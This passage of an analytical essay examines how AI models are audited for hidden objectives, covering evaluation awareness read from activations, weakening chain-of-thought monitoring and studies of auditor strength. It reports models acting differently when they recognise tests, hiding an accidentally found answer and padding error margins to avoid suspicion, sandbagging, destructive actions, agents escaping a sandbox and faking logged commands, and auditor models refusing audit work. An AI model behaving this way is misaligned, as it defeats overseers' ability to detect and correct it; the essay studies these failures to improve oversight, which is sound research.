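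The 5% threshold is low. The judge also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% doesn't stand out from ordinary coding work. The figures of 16% and 26% are more convincing, but they don't mean the model spent much of its time thinking about tests. If the 50 descriptions were independent, the rate would reach 26% if about six in every thousand descriptions mentioned a test.

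A model can also recognise a benchmark without suspecting scrutiny. NLA text for SWE-bench Verified sometimes named the benchmark, which is public and well known, but a model could identify it and have no reason to change its behaviour. The destructive-coding result is more worrying for an auditor looking for a hidden objective, because a model that recognised that test would know which behaviour to avoid.

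### Three checks and a failure

Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should make recognition more or less likely and checked whether their measure changed as expected. In one such check, they compared evaluations with real use.

In another, they made a steering vector for test awareness from two matched prompts, only one of which said the model was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. This worked even on sets of exam questions where the model never mentioned a test.

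They also had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

These checks make it likely that the measure responds to how test-like a situation is, but they are weaker evidence that it tracks a belief the model acts on. An NLA that only detected exam-like wording would also mention tests less often after a realistic rewrite. The steering check is nearly circular, because adding a "this is a test" direction to the activations should make any working NLA mention tests, whether or not the direction changes the model's behaviour.

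On the blackmail test, the measure found less awareness than the model openly stated, partly because the researchers read only 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long. If the model's remark about a test took up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens would miss it about 61% of the time. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because the NLA text for tokens right next to such remarks didn't mention a test either. Evidently, NLA text can omit recognition that the model has just stated, so the absence of any mention of a test is weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in one.

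A simple black-box alternative is to show the model the transcript afterwards and ask whether it came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might also work, but they prefer NLAs because a model rereading the whole transcript could notice clues it missed the first time, and because a deceptive model could lie. Both reasons are sensible, but without a direct comparison it is unknown how much white-box access helps detect awareness.

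### What activations added in the Mythos Preview audit

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reports the company's tests of the model. In automated audits, an AI auditor put the model through simulated scenarios. The researchers removed scenarios that told the model about testing or monitoring, then ran the verbaliser, the half of an NLA that writes text, on the token that opens each of the model's turns.

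Recognition of a test appeared in 7.6% of turns, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% showed ambiguous signs. Unspoken recognition appeared in 28.7% of conversations. In real internal coding sessions, the verbaliser flagged 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. Anthropic cautions that false alarms might be more common in higher-stakes real use, which would more closely resemble the audit scenarios.

In one scenario close to the Halden case, the system prompt told the model to work sponsors' products into its cooking advice without telling the user. The model responded as if the situation were real, but the verbaliser's text included "Meta-evaluation context about advertising integrity". An auditor who suspected a commercial bias would naturally write scenarios like this one, so a capable target might recognise them as tests.

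Anthropic checked the verbaliser against a probe, which scores activations directly. The two agreed only weakly, so at least one must have been wrong about many turns. The researchers were most confident in the cases that both tools flagged, including the one about sponsors.

White-box access also let the researchers run an experiment that no black-box auditor could. They subtracted vectors representing awareness of tests from the activations of an early version of the model, then repeated the audits. The model mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Its deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with the vectors subtracted, it misbehaved less than an unmodified Opus 4.6.

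This is somewhat reassuring, because a serious fault that the model hid only during tests might have shown up. But the researchers could not subtract a larger multiple without making the output degenerate, and they showed only that the model mentioned tests less, not that it had stopped recognising them.

Behaviour usually revealed a problem first, and activations then helped explain it. In one episode, an early version of Mythos Preview came across the answer to its task by accident, submitted it without disclosing this, and reported a wider margin of error than it needed to avoid suspicion. Its written reasoning already showed this. The activations added evidence that it had found the answer by accident, because features connected with cheating became active only after the answer appeared. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic was fairly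 confident that such episodes were attempts to finish a user's task by unwanted means and not signs of an unrelated hidden goal.

The Opus 4.6 audit followed the same order. In automated behavioural tests, the model sometimes ignored a tool's result and reported its own answer instead. NLA text then suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance, and a separate white-box method supported this.

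Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied an unspoken motive that they could manipulate. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA text did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text and turned the edit into a steering vector, the model gave odd numbers more often. The behaviour was brittle and did not recur through the public API. A black-box auditor could also have found the cause by removing the formula, since the model then always gave an odd number. A planted objective is harder to find this way because it isn't in the prompt.

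### From Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.2

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, like Opus 4.8 before it, showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading, not all of it verbalised. Mythos 5 also sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. These actions were visible in its behaviour, and interpretability tools showed that the model represented them as transgressions while taking them.

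For the Mythos 5.2 card in November, Anthropic used a stricter measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

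cheema's complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. The direction matters a great deal. A model might refuse a harmful request because it has spotted the test, in which case the audit makes it look safer than it is. Or it might go along with the request because it takes the scenario for fiction, in which case the audit makes it look worse.

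A black-box experiment from the same month gives part of the answer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stricter safeguards, took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

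Anthropic's white-box scores for the two generations differed by only eight points (35% and 43%). The black-box experiment found a much larger difference, but it covered a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The two methods also measure different things, since a model may react differently to being told about a test than to suspecting one itself.

peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated far less than Opus 5.5 across a benchmark of such traps, in about 10% of runs against 30%. But on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 did exploit them. peralice concluded that it lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, and that the large improvement was confined to recognisable traps. For a black-box auditor, this is the worrying case, because the model's score improved more than its conduct did.

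Newer models also seem better at acting covertly. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 reports somewhat stronger covert capabilities than in earlier models, and thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes a further increase in the next version. Anthropic decided both times that its existing argument that the risk was acceptable still held, and thezvi agreed for now about Mythos 5.2.

### Written reasoning as a weaker source of evidence

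Black-box auditors can also look for a motive in a model's written reasoning, but that evidence is getting weaker. Developers typically have one AI agent check another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had warned in May that such methods could deteriorate, in *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

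One reason is that newer models can do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September. Without written working, it could solve competition maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

Newer models also have more control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI measures this by telling a model to follow some rule as it reasons, such as avoiding a certain word. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 managed this only 0.3% of the time in long passages of reasoning, which OpenAI considered encouraging, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. By September, success rates on shorter passages were 1.7% for GPT-5.5, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra,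 according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The March figure isn't directly comparable, because control is harder to keep up over longer passages.

A model with more control over its reasoning isn't necessarily more deceptive. In AISI's tests of this control, researchers told the model what to leave out, and even recent models struggled to keep this up when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. OpenAI reported that Astra produced about half as many signs of serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But in OpenAI's behavioural tests, Astra reasoned about how the evaluation worked and sometimes deliberately underperformed, which gives auditors less reason to trust the evidence of its good behaviour.

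*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study from November 2026, compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to a summary in Инк, a Russian business magazine, the loss of transparency came from the models' design, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as from greater capability. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor.

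Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI altered its models' architecture so that they can think for longer before producing each token of written reasoning. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI says it did not intend for Astra to write out its reasoning less often. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nonetheless expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor.

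These trends support the prediction that stronger targets will weaken black-box audits, although none of the studies measured how often an auditor found a hidden objective. OpenAI has moved towards white-box methods in response. It now uses activation probes as the first of several layers of monitoring, followed by models that review reasoning and tool use, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI tested the system on records of a July incident in which its agents escaped a restricted environment and later broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The result covers all the layers together, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

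### Whether white-box measures are weakening too

Anthropic's figures don't show white-box checks getting worse on newer models, but they probably wouldn't show a decline even if there were one, because the method changed from one model to the next.

| Model | What Anthropic read | What counted as awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 50 random tokens per transcript | Any description that referred to a test | 16% of destructive-coding tests |
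| Mythos Preview | The token that opens each turn | A description that referred to a test | 6.8% of turns |
| Mythos 5.2 | Whole transcripts, using several kinds of evidence | Recognition that shaped a concrete choice | 43% of transcripts |

The four scores from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.2 are easier to compare because they share a scale. If the scenarios and the investigator also stayed the same, the increase suggests that newer models recognise more tests or that the tools read those models better, and neither would be a decline. But if Anthropic used a more capable investigator on the newer models, some of the increase could be due to that change.

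Detecting a decline requires knowing how often the tools miss recognition that is present. Spoken recognition allows a rough estimate for Mythos Preview. hugobowne's notes on the system card, in *Evaluation Awareness*, divide the 7.6% of turns into 6.5% with unspoken recognition only, 0.8% with spoken recognition only, and 0.3% with both. So the model spoke of a test in 1.1% of turns, and the verbaliser detected recognition in only about 27% of those.

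If the verbaliser missed unspoken recognition just as often, the true rate would be about 25% of turns rather than 6.8%. That estimate is very rough, because the verbaliser read only the start of each turn and the model may not have recognised the test until later. Still, repeating the calculation for each new model with the same reading method would give some indication of whether the tools were missing more.

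The scenarios that Anthropic removed because they contained information about testing could provide another check, since researchers would know that the model had this information and could measure how often the tools detected it. A pass would prove little, because a tool might only be repeating words from the prompt, but a failure rate that rose from one model to the next would be a clear warning.

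Without such a check, a falling score would be hard to interpret. If the next model scored 20% instead of 43%, it might recognise fewer tests, or it might recognise them in a form the tools can't detect.

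## How audit success varies with the strength of the auditor

The target of pre-release audits changes with every release, so these audits can't show what a stronger auditor would have found. Researchers can only learn that by giving several auditors the same material. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026) made this comparison with nine models, although they were looking for sabotaged research rather than a model's hidden objective.

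### Nine models looking for sabotaged research

A misaligned AI model doing safety research could corrupt the results. To simulate this, a human researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, then redid nine of them with deliberate flaws, some twice, for a total of 12 sabotaged versions. An auditor read the record of one version, including the final report, code, results and logs of the work, then gave a probability of sabotage and suggested what the flaws might be. Each of the nine auditor models audited all 22 records twice, with a different prompt each time.

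The researchers scored the probabilities by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged record gives a higher probability than a randomly chosen audit of an honest one, with ties counted as half. Suppose an auditor gives two sabotaged records 70% and 40%, and two honest ones 50% and 20%. The sabotaged record gets the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would score 0.5. The two best models were GPT-6 Astra, which scored 0.743, and Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 0.731.

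Shenoy, Zang and colleagues compared auditing with general capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The index's correlation with AUROC was 0.59 by Pearson's measure, which measures linear association, and 0.67 by Spearman's, which uses only the models' ranks. Its correlation with the share of planted flaws that a model identified was stronger, at 0.84 (Pearson) and 0.82 (Spearman). Fable 5.1 identified the largest share, 37.1%, counting partial identifications as half.

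If that difference is real, a benchmark like *AuditBench* could overstate how much a stronger auditor would help a company. *AuditBench* measures whether an auditor can name a behaviour that is certainly there, which resembles identifying a flaw. A company also has to decide whether its model has a hidden objective at all, which is closer to what AUROC measures.

### People with AI help against AI alone

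Twenty-five people also audited the records, spending 90 minutes of active work on each. They could use AI agents and run experiments, they received two ready-made audits by Claude Opus 4.8, and they were told the correct answer after each audit. The AI auditors had none of these advantages. Even with them, people scored an AUROC of 0.588 and identified 21.9% of the flaws. Among the 15 who described their experience and had a score for the major flaws, those with more machine-learning experience did not clearly do better.

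Part of the models' lead may come from newer AI, because the human auditors could use only models released by 1 June 2026, before Astra and Fable 5.1. The lead is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for Astra's 0.154 AUROC advantage over people runs from −0.11 to 0.39. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues conclude that the best models probably beat people at identifying flaws and possibly at telling sabotaged records from honest ones.

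Neither group was accurate enough to screen large numbers of projects. At a threshold of 50%, people flagged 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged records and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. If only 1% of real projects were sabotaged, the share of flagged projects that were sabotaged would be

0.01 × 0.545 / (0.01 × 0.545 + 0.99 × 0.347) ≈ 1.6%.

An auditor screening models for planted objectives would have the same problem if few models had one.

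### Why this is not a scaling law

Shenoy, Zang and colleagues say that nine related models can't establish a scaling law that would predict how well a more capable auditor would do. Six are Claude models and three are GPT models. They cover a narrow range of capability and differ in ways that the index doesn't capture. The researchers had also developed the auditing prompts on four of the ten projects. Even if the nine models were independent, a correlation of 0.59 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.90.

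Newer models did not always do better either. Claude Sonnet 5 identified about 11% of the flaws, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, identified about 19%. More attempts could help as much as a better model. Taking the better of Astra's two diagnoses for each flaw raised its score from 32.6% to 42.4%, above the score of a single Fable 5.1 report, though this assumes someone can tell which diagnosis is right. Combining runs similarly accounted for the rise from 13% to 42% in Bricken and colleagues' audits.

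No human or model auditor identified anything in the two attacks that the saboteur had rated hardest to catch. Two attacks are a very small sample, but an insider would presumably also choose a well-hidden objective, and average scores could rise a lot without such cases becoming easier to find.

All of this evidence concerns black-box auditing, because the auditors read text and had no access to any model's activations. It covers only part of black-box auditing, since the records already contained the suspect's work. Someone auditing the invented Halden model would first have to think of prompts that bring out the bias. The study supports the expectation that stronger models read evidence better, but it can't show whether they would gain more from white-box tools.

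### What limits a strong auditor in practice

A capable model may refuse to audit. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, gave five models logs of AI agents' work that people had already checked for misbehaviour. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and around 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to do the task. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept the original wording so that they could compare their results with an earlier study. Counting such refusals as failures in an experiment on auditor strength would make the strongest models look like poor auditors.

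GPT-5.6 Sol identified 31.8% of the flaws in the sabotage study, more than people did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, relied on it to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents had exchanged. They delegated most of the reading to Sol agents, which often managed sub-agents, and used about $400,000 of API credits.

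The Sol agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators struggled to check. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. When one attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, a Sol agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent then said the first might have overstated the problem.

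METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody could have read that much material in the time available. The investigators also couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them, since about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of Sol.

White-box tools such as natural language autoencoders (NLAs) would probably increase the volume. But a text-only auditor also depends on the text being genuine, and these tools could help with that weakness. METR estimates that agents faked some of their recorded commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes it found were small tests and easy to spot. If agents learned to fake commands well, saved activations might offer a second source of evidence.

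### White-box tools in the hands of different auditors

No published experiment seems to have given both white-box tools and the best black-box tools to weak and strong auditors of models trained to hide an objective. Sheshadri and colleagues used a single auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* varied the resources that Petri's auditor received, such as a real codebase or sample transcripts of the target. Bazzani and Mossing varied the NLA, and Wang and colleagues varied the target.

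Minder and colleagues' work on activation differences comes closest to testing whether the benefit of white-box access depends on the auditor's strength. White-box access gave GPT-5 a smaller advantage than it gave a weaker auditor. But the target models weren't trained to conceal anything, and the black-box tools were limited.

Karvonen and colleagues also used several auditors, and activation-reading tools helped none of their three frontier models predict the effects of prompt edits. One of these tools, the NLA, lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 0.139 but GPT-5.5's by only 0.007, although Gemini was only slightly weaker without tools. A researcher who tested only these two auditors would find that the NLA's effect differed by 0.13, and could easily mistake one model's trouble with one tool for an effect of capability.

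A much stronger auditor might not have gained from the NLA on that task either. A separate model judged whether the NLA's text contained clues supporting each proposed cause. It found clues for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that didn't. Adding these judgements to the transcript-only predictions improved their score by 0.001, though the clues might add more in an audit for a planted objective.

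### An experiment with two auditors, two target sizes and two kinds of access

The missing experiment needs at least eight conditions, in which a weak and a strong auditor each investigate small and large targets, with and without white-box tools. At each target size, the auditor effect is how much more the tools raise the strong auditor's success rate than the weak one's. Comparing this effect between small and large targets shows whether it depends on target size.

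Suppose every success rate is near 50%, each condition has *n* independent runs, and the true difference between two advantages is 10 percentage points. That difference combines four success rates, so its standard error is √(4 × 0.25/*n*) = 1/√*n*. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires it to be about 2.8 standard errors, so *n* = (2.8/0.10)² = 784 runs per condition.

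| 10-point difference to detect | Runs per condition | Conditions | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two auditors' advantages, at one target size | 784 | 4 | 3,136 |
| Between two auditors' advantages, averaged over both target sizes | 392 | 8 | 3,136 |
| Between the auditor effects at the two target sizes | 1,568 | 8 | 12,544 |

Repeating two of *AuditBench*'s configurations with a second auditor may not be enough. *AuditBench* ran 896 audits for each set of tools, but these runs aren't independent, because each target accounts for 16 of them. Some targets are easier than others, which does little harm if every auditor investigates the same ones, since each target's difficulty then cancels out. A larger problem is that the change in the white-box advantage between auditors may itself vary from target to target. Tools' effects do vary between targets, as the effect of Petri's transcripts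 did on *AuditBench*.

If the change varies between targets with a standard deviation *s*, and each of *K* targets gets *m* runs per condition, the standard error is about √((*s*² + 1/*m*)/*K*). The experiment needs a standard error of about 3.6 points. With *s* at 20 points and 16 runs per condition, that requires about 80 targets of each size, or 5,120 runs per size and 10,240 in all. With *s* at 30 points, it requires at least 71 targets, however many runs each one gets, and *AuditBench* has 56. Those 56 cover only 14 behaviours, with four versions of each. If the four versions respond alike, the standard error is at least 5.3 points even with *s* at 20. Adding new behaviours would therefore reduce the error more than adding runs on the existing ones.

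The cost looks manageable for a large developer. Karvonen and colleagues paid at most about $2 for each complete investigation by Claude Opus 4.6, excluding the cost of running the target. At ten times that price, 10,240 audits would cost about $205,000, roughly half of what METR used in credits. Building the targets and their white-box tools would cost extra.

An apparent gain from white-box tools may only reflect better questioning if the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore recommends a black-box comparison with the same budget and the same record of questions and answers. When its models explained themselves truthfully, black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method, so the experiment needs targets that conceal or misstate their reasons. The helper models should also stay the same when the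 auditor changes. In *AuditBench*, Haiku 4.5 writes the scaffold's prompts and filters the sparse autoencoder's features, so upgrading it along with the auditor would also improve the tools.

For the two target sizes, models from one family would be better than the Llama and Qwen versions of the *AuditBench* targets. The researchers would have to match the strength and concealment of the hidden behaviour, and also watch general training quality, which can make the behaviour easier or harder to detect. In Wang and colleagues' medical models, one white-box tool revealed less of a gender bias when the model had kept more of its ordinary chat ability, but more of a race bias when the model was more accurate at the medical task.

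The experiment should include models with no hidden objective, so that it measures false alarms as well as correct guesses. It should also use several auditors at each level of strength. With only one auditor per level, a result like Gemini's could decide the outcome.
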